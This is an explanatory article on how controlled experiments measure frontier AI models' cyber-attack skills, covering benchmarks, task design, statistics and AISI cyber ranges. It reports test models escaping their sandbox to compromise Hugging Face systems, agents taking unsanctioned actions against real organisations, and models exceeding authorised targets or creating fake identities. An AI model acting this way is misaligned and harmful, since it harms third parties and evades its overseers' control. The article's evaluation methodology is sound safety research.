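# Controlled experiments on the security capabilities of frontier AI models

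## What a controlled experiment on AI security skill is

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and run computer code, which makes them useful both for breaking into computer systems and for protecting them. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers therefore test the security skills of the most capable models, known as frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has done so since 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs similar tests, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models before release. Much of this testing does not consist of controlled experiments, and how far a reader can trust a claim such as "the new model is better at hacking" depends largely on whether it comes from one.

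### The basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses the flaw, for instance to make a machine run the attacker's instructions. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and evaluators often supply the flaw to measure exploitation alone. AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete exploit.

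A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that uses these tools over many steps is called an agent. Models read and write text as tokens, which are fragments of words, and the token budget is the number of tokens an agent may read and write in one attempt. Safeguards are the refusal training and filters that stop a model from helping with attacks. Evaluators often switch them off to measure the model's underlying skill.

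The system under test includes the model version, the scaffold, the settings and the safeguards, and a result applies to that combination. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then tightened the default restrictions so far that, as it acknowledges, the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether they are compared on the exploit test or on their usefulness to customers working within the restrictions.

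The unit of testing is the task, which is one security problem with a stated goal, a starting state and a rule for success. A run is one attempt by one system at one task from a fresh starting state, and the solve rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over the tasks. Many tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, self-contained hacking problems in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the "flag". Larger tasks use a cyber range, a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps.

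The tests have grown harder as the models have improved. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by Irregular, a company that builds such tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a progression from multiple-choice questions to puzzles from hacking competitions, and then to tasks that isolate one practical skill. Simulated networks followed, but these also soon become too easy. AISI spent five months on its hardest one, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Some tests now involve real products. In one by Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. Release decisions depend on test results because the large developers have committed to thresholds. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that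 names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how reaching a threshold triggers further safeguards or limits on deployment. Governments have begun to use the same kind of evidence. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

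### Changing one thing at a time

A controlled experiment changes one factor, keeps the others fixed, and compares the outcomes. Suppose a new model solves more tasks than an old one, but the evaluator also gave it twenty times the token budget. The gap could come from the model, the budget, or both, and more careful scoring would not show which. If both models had used the same budget, scaffold, and tasks, the evaluator could attribute the gap to the model.

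The same model can behave differently from one run to the next. If one model succeeds once and another fails once, the difference may be luck, so evaluators have to repeat each task. A new model may also differ from its predecessor in size, training data and training method all at once, so the experiment can show that the new version does better but not which change was responsible.

Many striking results are demonstrations, which prove that something can happen but not how often. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in one of OpenAI's internal security tests had escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident was unplanned, but it provides the same kind of evidence as a demonstration. Without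 a comparison, we can't tell whether an older model, or the same model with fewer tools, would have done the same.

A leaderboard has the opposite weakness, giving plenty of numbers but obscuring the comparisons behind them. The *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), a ranking by the American consultancy Booz Allen, tests models head to head under consistent conditions, so it may well rest on a sound experiment. But it combines two dimensions into one score, so two models with the same total can have quite different strengths. Ranks also change for reasons unrelated to a model's skill. The index recently grew from 18 models to 30, and newcomers took 40% of the top ten places, which pushes older models down even if they perform as before.

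Home-made leaderboards, which readers assemble from separate reports, are worse. In April 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks, in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. When the institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the newcomer scored 71.4%, and anyone who set the two figures side by side would have put Mythos Preview ahead. In the later comparison itself, though, Mythos Preview stood at 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The order flips. (Whether a gap of under three points means anything in either direction is a matter of statistics.)

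### Four comparisons

Evaluators most often compare one model with another. In December 2026, AISI reported on three OpenAI models it had tested on the same simulated company network with their safeguards disabled. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol broke in on none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A gap that wide leaves little doubt that the two Astra models are better than Sol at attacking this network, though success rates also depend on how unfinished runs are counted.

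A ranking can show that one model beats another, but not whether either is dangerous. Developers partly address this with what Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release, the new one is probably safe too. A higher score means only that the new model needs further assessment.

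An experiment can also compare a model with itself under different settings. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' solve rates changed as they used more tokens. On AISI's 71 CTF tasks, with five runs per task, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. A test with a much lower limit would have recorded many of the late successes as failures, and readers would have mistaken a shortage of tokens for a lack of skill. Experiments can also vary a model's safeguards. SecureBio, a group that tests for biological misuse, examined one version of GPT-6.2 Astra under several safeguard configurations (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early variant with the outer filters switched off rarely refused the requests in one misuse test. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused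 them all.

Such comparisons isolate the effect of a setting, but only for the models and scaffold tested. McFadyen and colleagues note that where extra tokens brought little improvement, a different scaffold might still have brought more.

Comparing a model with people gives its results a reference point, but only if people attempted the same tasks under stated conditions, which often they did not. GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task (working out what a program does without its source code) in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, and AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours, Digital Today reported. Comparing a measured time with an estimate on a single task suggests that the model can be very fast at some expert work, but doesn't show that it is generally seventy times faster than an expert. AISI also grades tasks by the experience they usually require, and on that scale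 models went from apprentice-level tasks (less than a year of experience) in 2023 to expert-level ones (typically ten years or more) in 2025. Solving expert-level tasks is still less than doing an expert's job, which requires chaining many different tasks together.

The remaining comparison is between people with AI and people without it, and the difference in what they achieve is the uplift. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, the American research institute RAND gave people three complete attack sequences to carry out, some with the help of AI models that included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest sequence, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more skilled participants, but most of the study's estimates were statistically insignificant, meaning that chance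 alone could plausibly account for them. Nearly everyone failed the harder sequences with or without AI, so completion rates could not show whether AI had helped people get further before failing. The study is decent evidence that the models it tested did not turn novices into capable attackers, but those models date from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Capability, propensity, uplift and risk

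These comparisons support four kinds of claim, which public discussion often confuses. Capability is what a system can do when directed to. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Uplift, as above, is how much better people perform with its help, and risk concerns the resulting real-world harm.

A test of capability can also produce unplanned evidence about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do unasked. During an AISI evaluation of cyber skill in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took "unsanctioned action" on 19 occasions, some of it against real people and organisations, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute knew of no real-world harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to mirror the tools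 an attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk tests afterwards.

Propensity also depends heavily on the situation, so a single number is rarely enough to describe it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that, in independent tests described in OpenAI's system card, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. The 0% may be accurate for the test that produced it, but it isn't a general measure of restraint.

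A model's capability also differs from its uplift, which is how much it helps a human attacker. The distinction matters in practice because developers' thresholds, Frontier Model Forum finds, converge on two worries: models that significantly help people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and systems that carry out whole attacks with no human involved. Runs in which an agent works alone bear directly on the second worry, but testing the first requires human participants. AISI's December test had none, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

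Risk is the furthest removed from what a solve rate measures. CSIS argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, so the risk depends on who the attacker is and what they already have. A criminal group with skilled staff may gain little from a model that would greatly help a beginner. Risk also depends on the target's defences. Nobody was watching AISI's December network, and Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

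Sceptics in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, even though it matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. This is a fair objection to inferring harm directly from benchmark scores, but a much weaker one to the benchmarks themselves, because whether a model's skill leads to damage also depends on safeguards, defenders and what attackers choose to do.

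### A hypothetical study

In a hypothetical study, an evaluator has early access to a new model, B, and to its predecessor, A. The evaluator wants to know which model is better at exploiting known weaknesses in self-contained systems, and how B compares with security professionals. Each model attempts each of 60 tasks 5 times, for 300 runs per model and 600 in all.

For the question about A and B, the model is the factor that changes. The evaluator gives both the same tasks, scaffold, tools, instructions and token budget, and treats their safeguards alike. On each task *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the share of A's five runs that succeed and *b*ᵢ the share of B's. The result is the average difference over the tasks:

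D = (1/60) × Σ (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)

If B solves a task in four runs out of five and A in two, that task contributes 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 to the sum. Every task counts once for each model, so neither model can score lower because it was given harder tasks. D also equals B's solve rate minus A's.

A clearly positive D would support only the narrow claim that, under this scaffold and budget, B exploits known weaknesses in self-contained systems more often than A does. The claim doesn't cover finding new weaknesses, moving through a defended network or helping a beginner. The result also wouldn't answer the evaluator's other question, how B compares with professionals, because the 600 runs include no people. That comparison requires professionals to attempt the same tasks under conditions that the evaluator can state.

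## Choosing tasks that match the claim

Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical study gave models A and B 60 quiz questions about security instead of 60 systems to break into. Even if everything else stayed the same and the arithmetic were flawless, the result would be poor evidence about exploiting weaknesses. The study would lack construct validity, which means that a test measures the capability its users say it measures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates this from external validity, which is whether results from test conditions carry over to real ones. A set of exploitation tasks can measure exploitation well in a laboratory and still predict little about attacks on a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

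The guide advises evaluators to define the capability and state what the definition excludes before they look for tests. It is written mainly for question-and-answer tests, but it notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. The advice is hard to follow when the claim is vague, as it often is in developers' safety policies.

### Turning OpenAI's Critical level into tasks

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity and build "functional" exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks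 on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI offered three main pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests the ability to build exploits for known flaws. It also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal set of 20 newer flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments of one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, it found unknown flaws and turned them into working exploits. Whether these results qualify as Critical depends on four terms the announcement doesn't define.

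"Many" refers to systems, so an evaluator has to count systems. Twenty flaws in V8 can supply twenty tasks, but they cover only one system, and V8 is itself a component of a browser. Counted this way, the announcement covers at most three systems. A stricter test would specify in advance perhaps ten systems of different kinds and how many of them the model must break.

"Hardened" matters even more, because OpenAI's lower level, High, already covers automated operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. The boundary between the two levels therefore depends partly on the word "reasonably". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of several developers, and Meta's is closer to being testable. It refers to fully patched networks that require more than a password to log in, and to flaws that a team of human experts would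 need a month or more to find. For a software target, an evaluator could require the current version with every update installed and the maker's standard protections switched on.

A "functional" exploit could mean one that merely crashes a program or one that gives the attacker control of the computer. Astra's browser exploit escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the host computer, which would satisfy almost any definition. But an exploit that works once in fifty tries is worth much less to most attackers than one that works every time, so the evaluator would have to specify both the required effect and the required success rate on fresh copies of the target.

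OpenAI's announcement also paraphrases "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition. Someone who corrected the model at every tenth step would break the formal rule but not the paraphrase. OpenAI also doesn't specify what the experts did during the assessments. A clear rule would let people choose the target and set up the machine, and would count any later message to the model as an intervention.

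There is strong evidence that Astra can build functional zero-day exploits, but little evidence that it can do so for "many" systems. That may be enough to decide on safeguards, where acting too early usually does less harm than acting too late, but it is not enough to establish whether Astra meets the stated threshold. Jackson and colleagues find the same weaknesses in thresholds across the industry: vague qualifiers, yes-or-no cut-offs, and uncertainty over whether a threshold applies to the model alone or to the model in expert hands. They would prefer quantitative thresholds. The AI company Magic, for example, uses a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. Such thresholds are easier to check, though someone still has to choose the tasks on which to measure the cost.

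### Kinds of task

Evaluators can choose from several types of task, which differ in the skills they test and the work needed to build and score them.

| Family | Skill covered | Realism | Cost of building | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | Knowledge of flaws, tools and tactics | Low, as the model operates nothing | Low | Answer key |
| CTF tasks | Solving a self-contained security puzzle, often by exploiting a planted flaw | Moderate, as the software is usually small and the puzzle has a known solution | Low when competitions supply the puzzles | Match with the hidden string |
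| Reproducing known vulnerabilities | Triggering or exploiting a real flaw, often from a description | High for the software, but with no defenders | High by hand, lower with automation | Run the attack on vulnerable and repaired versions |
| Finding and patching flaws | Spotting a flaw, or removing it without breaking the program | High for the software | High, as each task needs an exploit, a patch and tests | Hard for finding, easier for patching |

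Quizzes are easy to run, but it is difficult to write questions that resist memorisation and still reflect what attackers do (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*). Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks require the model to act, and a program can check the answer. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions, and *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 from New York University's annual competition, in categories from cryptography to web security.

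Two well-known benchmarks test models on real flaws. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 rebuilt web applications with critical flaws, and an agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight kinds of damage, such as altering the database. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. Agents receive a description of the flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. A crash proves that the flaw exists, but taking control of a machine requires much more, so a CyberGym score is weaker evidence about "functional" exploits than the benchmark's large number of tasks might suggest.

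For defence, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real systems with 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw has three tasks, to detect it, exploit it and patch it, making 120 in total. A patch counts if the program still passes its tests and the supplied exploit no longer works, although another exploit may still work. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) combines these stages in each of its 920 tasks, where agents find a flaw, prove it exists and repair it. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can notice an intruder in a network, which is also part of defence.

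Published scores for these benchmarks go out of date quickly. The best result on CVE-Bench was 13% in March 2025. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on the original version of the benchmark. Scores have risen, but the size of the rise is uncertain because auditors had found faults in the original version, which its makers later corrected, and at least one published evaluation used only 34 of the 40 tasks.

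The launch scores of the other benchmarks are best treated as historical, because the models tested are at least a year old and CVE-Bench results show how much can change in a year. In Cybench's 2024 tests, agents could solve only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. In 2025, GPT-5 reached 22% on CyberGym, and the best agents on BountyBench detected 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and patched 90%, with up to three attempts each.

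### From a threat model to a list of tasks

A benchmark's tasks should follow from a threat model, which is an account of who attacks whom, by what means and with what resources. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an unusually full example. They began with more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and chose seven typical kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They then used incident data and experts' cost estimates to look for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. Finally, they picked 50 unpublished tasks that test the skills needed at those stages: 2 trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard.

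Phishing, one of the seven kinds of attack, remained a gap because a puzzle with a hidden string can't show whether a message would fool anybody. The international guide warns that evaluators who want automatic scoring can drift into measuring whatever a machine can score.

A written list of required skills makes such gaps visible. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* separates each skill from the domain in which an attacker applies it, since reconnaissance from outside a network, for example, differs considerably from reconnaissance after a break-in. Its list includes staying hidden and building malicious tools as well as finding and exploiting flaws. Reporting these skills separately can show differences that an overall score hides. In the DeepMind test, the 2025 model Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 11 of 50 tasks overall, but on 40% of those about avoiding detection and 6.25%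 of those about exploitation.

The evaluator then needs a sampling frame, the full list from which to draw tasks. Zhu and colleagues considered every flaw published in the US National Vulnerability Database between 1 May and 14 June 2024. They kept critical flaws in free, open-source web applications that didn't depend on one platform and that they could reproduce. They published these rules, so readers can see what the sample represents and that it is probably biased towards flaws that are easy to set up. Evaluators should fix such rules before any model attempts a task. Otherwise, they could drop tasks after seeing which models failed them.

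A large set of tasks can still cover a narrow range of flaws. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so chance affects its score less than it would with 40. But the tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs, so they concern errors in how C and C++ programs handle memory. These errors are common and dangerous, but the score doesn't measure skill with other kinds of flaws, such as a website that fails to check who is logged in.

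The tasks should also vary in difficulty. In Cybench, the fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest, though such times are only a rough guide and need more care to turn into a proper scale. Wang and colleagues vary difficulty by changing how much the agent knows. In the hardest version it gets only the vulnerable source code, and in the easiest it also gets a description, a record of the crash and the official repair. This changes the skill as well as the difficulty, because the hardest version tests discovery and the easiest tests whether the agent can work backwards from a patch. If an evaluator combines the two in one score, it is no longer clear which skill the score measures.

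Lastly, researchers have to prove that each task has a solution, because every model will fail a broken task, just as it would a very hard one. Cybench includes a solution script for every task, and its developers rerun these scripts automatically. Shao and colleagues started from 568 puzzles and validated 200 by hand, partly because old puzzles stop working when the software around them changes. For CVE-Bench, setting up one application and building a reference exploit usually took 5 to 24 person-hours.

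### Floors, ceilings and saturation

If nearly every task is too hard for both models, both score close to zero and the test can't distinguish them. This is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect occurs when nearly every task is too easy, so both models score close to the maximum.

The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, shows how much information this loses. It gives a system of skill *s* the following chance of solving a task of difficulty *d*:

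P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *d*))

Suppose model B's skill is one unit above A's. On a task whose difficulty lies halfway between them, B succeeds 62% of the time and A 38%, a gap of about 24 points. On a task four units easier, B succeeds 99% of the time and A 97%. The difference in skill is the same, but the gap is only 2 points, so an evaluator would need far more runs to detect it.

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models. Once Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, no later model could score higher. CVE-Bench is nearly saturated too, since a model that solves 90% of its 40 tasks leaves only four unsolved, and some of those may be faulty. A perfect score still shows that the model can do the tasks, which may be all that a safety threshold requires.

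When tasks are so hard that most models score near zero, partial credit helps distinguish between them. Cybench breaks its tasks into intermediate questions, so a model that finds the flaw but can't exploit it scores higher than one that finds nothing. When models solve nearly every task, the only way to distinguish between them is to use harder tasks.

### From solving puzzles to attacking organisations

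People often infer from a high CTF score that a model could attack organisations. The inference needs all of these premises:

1. The model solved the tasks through skill, and not because it had seen the answers or because the scoring was faulty.
2. The tasks exercise the skills that an attack on an organisation requires.
3. Those skills carry over from small puzzles to large, real systems.
4. The model can link the separate steps into a whole attack.
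5. It can do so while defenders respond.

Contamination and scoring checks can establish the premise about skill for a particular test, but the premise about coverage is only partly true. Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen CTF tasks are "effective proxies for real-world hacking", and some of their tasks involve flaws from real products. But Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) sorted benchmarks by attack stage in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* and found very limited coverage of delivering an attack, installing malicious software and controlling it afterwards.

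Evidence on whether puzzle skills carry over to real software is mixed. In 2025, Cybench's agent design, which was built for puzzles, exploited 2.5% of the flaws in CVE-Bench, even with five attempts and a description of each flaw. A team of agents with better tools exploited 13%. Later models did much better on the same applications, so the gap between puzzles and real software was at least partly due to the limits of the models and tools of the time.

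A model that can complete each step of an attack may still fail to link them. If an attack took ten steps and a model had a 0.9 probability of succeeding at each, independently and without retries, it would complete the attack with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real agents can retry, which raises the figure, but a mistake that alerts a defender can end the attempt, which lowers it. CTF tasks seldom penalize noisy attacks, so they provide almost no evidence on the premise about defenders. Simulated networks and real targets provide more direct evidence about both linking steps and defenders.

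A model can therefore score highly on CTF challenges and still be unable to attack a defended organisation. Low scores used to be more useful evidence. If a model failed easy puzzles after a serious effort to bring out its best performance, it was unlikely to manage a whole intrusion, so developers could rule out some dangers. Developers can no longer use this argument for leading models, which now solve expert-level tasks.

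Critics who think puzzles overstate ability point out, correctly, that a CTF player knows there is a flaw, knows roughly where to look, and faces software small enough to read. This is a good reason to limit the claim to what the tasks contain. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the instruments used to measure offensive AI overstate harm. They sent 225 manipulative prompts to each of two older chatbots. An automated grader judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had complied with 40% of the prompts, but a person who read those replies found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, human review lowered the figure from 60.9% to 45.8%. The grader had often mistaken neatly structured refusals for compliance.

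This is a serious warning about tests of safeguards in which one model grades another, even though a single person made the final judgements. It doesn't transfer directly to CTF tasks, where the agent either recovers the string or doesn't. The paper's second experiment is more relevant. A very small model, inside a pipeline of conventional security tools, found all nine flaws planted in a test program. With the hand-built parts switched off, it could trigger none of them. The pipeline had been tuned on those same nine flaws, so the perfect score is little guide to how it would do on other software, but the contrast shows how easily a reader can credit a model with the work of its scaffold.

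There is also good evidence that benchmarks can understate ability. The best agents scored about 20% on CyberGym, yet the researchers used them to find 34 zero-days in real projects. The scoring rule explains part of this gap. If an agent finds an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one, its input usually crashes the repaired version too, and the run counts as a failure. Riegler and colleagues add that a developer's result is only a lower bound, because someone with a better scaffold may get more out of the same model. However, many of the zero-days came from an open-ended search across 431 projects, and crashing a program isn't the same as breaking into a company.

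Both objections can be right, because they concern different claims. An attacker who will accept any flaw in any popular program can succeed with a model that fails most of its tasks, but an attacker who must get into one particular organisation needs a model that succeeds at nearly every step.

### Choosing the 60 tasks

The hypothetical study concerns known weaknesses, so each task should include a description of the flaw. A suitable threat model is an attacker who reads a public notice about a vulnerability and targets a machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. That attacker must understand the notice, locate the flaw and build an exploit that achieves a stated effect. The study should therefore exclude quiz questions, patching tasks, open-ended searches for new flaws, and tasks where causing a crash is enough to succeed.

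To limit contamination, the evaluator starts with every flaw published in the National Vulnerability Database during a three-month period after both models' training ended. Before the first run, the evaluator writes down rules that restrict the tasks to open-source software that runs on one machine, with at most one flaw per project. The evaluator then sorts the remaining flaws by type of software (web applications, network services and programs that open files) and into four levels of difficulty, and draws five at random from each of the 12 combinations, for a total of 60 tasks.

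The evaluator should not use A or B to set the difficulty bands. If the evaluator discarded every task that A solved in a trial, the remaining tasks would be unusually hard for A, and the comparison would be biased towards B. The evaluator can run the trial on a third, older model instead. The hardest band also has to stay within what a professional can finish in the time available, or the human participants will score at or near zero on it.

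Each task needs a reference exploit that works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one. At CVE-Bench's rate of 5 to 24 person-hours per task, 60 tasks would take 300 to 1,440 person-hours, not counting candidates that the evaluator has to abandon. The evaluator should report how many candidates were abandoned and why.

The balanced design affects what D means. It gives each of the 12 combinations equal weight, although most eligible flaws might be, for instance, easy ones in web applications. To estimate the difference for the whole frame, the evaluator can calculate the average difference D*c* within each combination *c* and weight it by *w*c, the share of eligible flaws that belong there:

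D(frame) = Σ *w*c × D*c*

If B's advantage were limited to hard flaws in network services, and such flaws were rare, D would be noticeably larger than D(frame). The evaluator should decide in advance which of the two to use to answer the study's question.

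## Simulated networks and real systems

Each of the 60 tasks in the hypothetical study has one machine with one known flaw and nobody monitoring it. Such machines are easy to copy, so models A and B can face identical conditions. This gives the study internal validity, meaning that the factor the evaluator changed caused the difference in results. Its external validity is weaker, because B's advantage may not carry over to a company with hundreds of machines, busy employees and a security team.

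More realistic tests are often harder to control. Suppose a company let the evaluator test both models on its working network, A on Monday and B on Thursday. The target would be real, but if an administrator installed an update on Wednesday, the update might explain any difference between the models' results. The evaluator also couldn't rerun Monday's attack under the same conditions, because the network would have changed. A cyber range avoids these problems by starting every run from the same copy of the network. Anything that would change by itself, such as employees at work or staff responding to alarms, has to follow a script or be left out.

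However, an evaluator can make a range more realistic with almost no loss of repeatability by adding strong authentication and recent updates, because a well-protected server is as easy to copy as a badly protected one. AISI's ranges moved in this direction during 2026.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built The Last Ones to find out whether models can link many steps into one attack. The model starts with access to a simulated corporate network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues describe 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, that include exploring the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. The network has roughly 20 machines on four subnetworks, according to the news report *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower,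 simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No completions (16 steps on average) | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs (22 steps on average) | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 runs, later 3 of 10 | Not solved |
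| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

The results for Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview come from AISI's April post. Digital Watch reported 2 completions for GPT-5.5, but a later AISI post gives 3. That post also gives the results for the newer Mythos Preview, which is a later checkpoint (saved stage) of the same model, so the name "Mythos Preview" alone doesn't identify which version AISI tested. With 10 runs each, one extra completion for GPT-5.5 isn't meaningful, and even the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance.

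The average number of steps describes the individual runs poorly. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. The failed runs therefore averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6's mean of 16, and much of Mythos Preview's advantage came from the complete runs. An attacker who wants the database cares about the completion rate, which was 3 in 10. Step counts give partial credit, so they are more useful for comparing the earlier models, none of which finished the range.

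Counting steps also treats them as equal, although one may take minutes and another hours. A model that found a shortcut past five steps could end up with a lower count than one that completed them all. A shorter chain is not necessarily easier to complete, since Cooling Tower, with 7 steps, remained unsolved for longer than The Last Ones, with 32. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that come before the control system, so their failures are not evidence about their skill with industrial equipment. Evaluators could measure that skill by starting some runs directly at the control system.

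AISI also appears to have raised its estimate of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) gives the institute's estimate as 14 hours, while AISI's post on Mythos Preview gives 20 hours and no reason for the higher figure. The change does not affect comparisons between models, but it does affect claims about how much human work a model can do. A model that finishes the range is credited with 43% more expert work under the higher estimate, although the attack chain still has 32 steps. Without an explanation, or times from people who have carried out the attack, the estimate should be read as no more precise than "about two working days".

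AISI concluded from its April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

### Zero Energy

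AISI's next range, Zero Energy, is the company network where it compared three OpenAI models in December, with their safeguards disabled. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the fictional company does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit*, the network has separate Windows account systems for its corporate, management and research parts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that looks for attacks on individual machines) runs automatically.

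The designers planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges, which guaranteed that a solution existed, but planted none in Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit a route by themselves in a network whose design had undergone threat modelling and a security review. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took part in the review and found no complete route to the target.

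Leaving out the planted route makes the test more realistic but makes failures harder to interpret. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI couldn't have told whether the models lacked skill or the network was secure.

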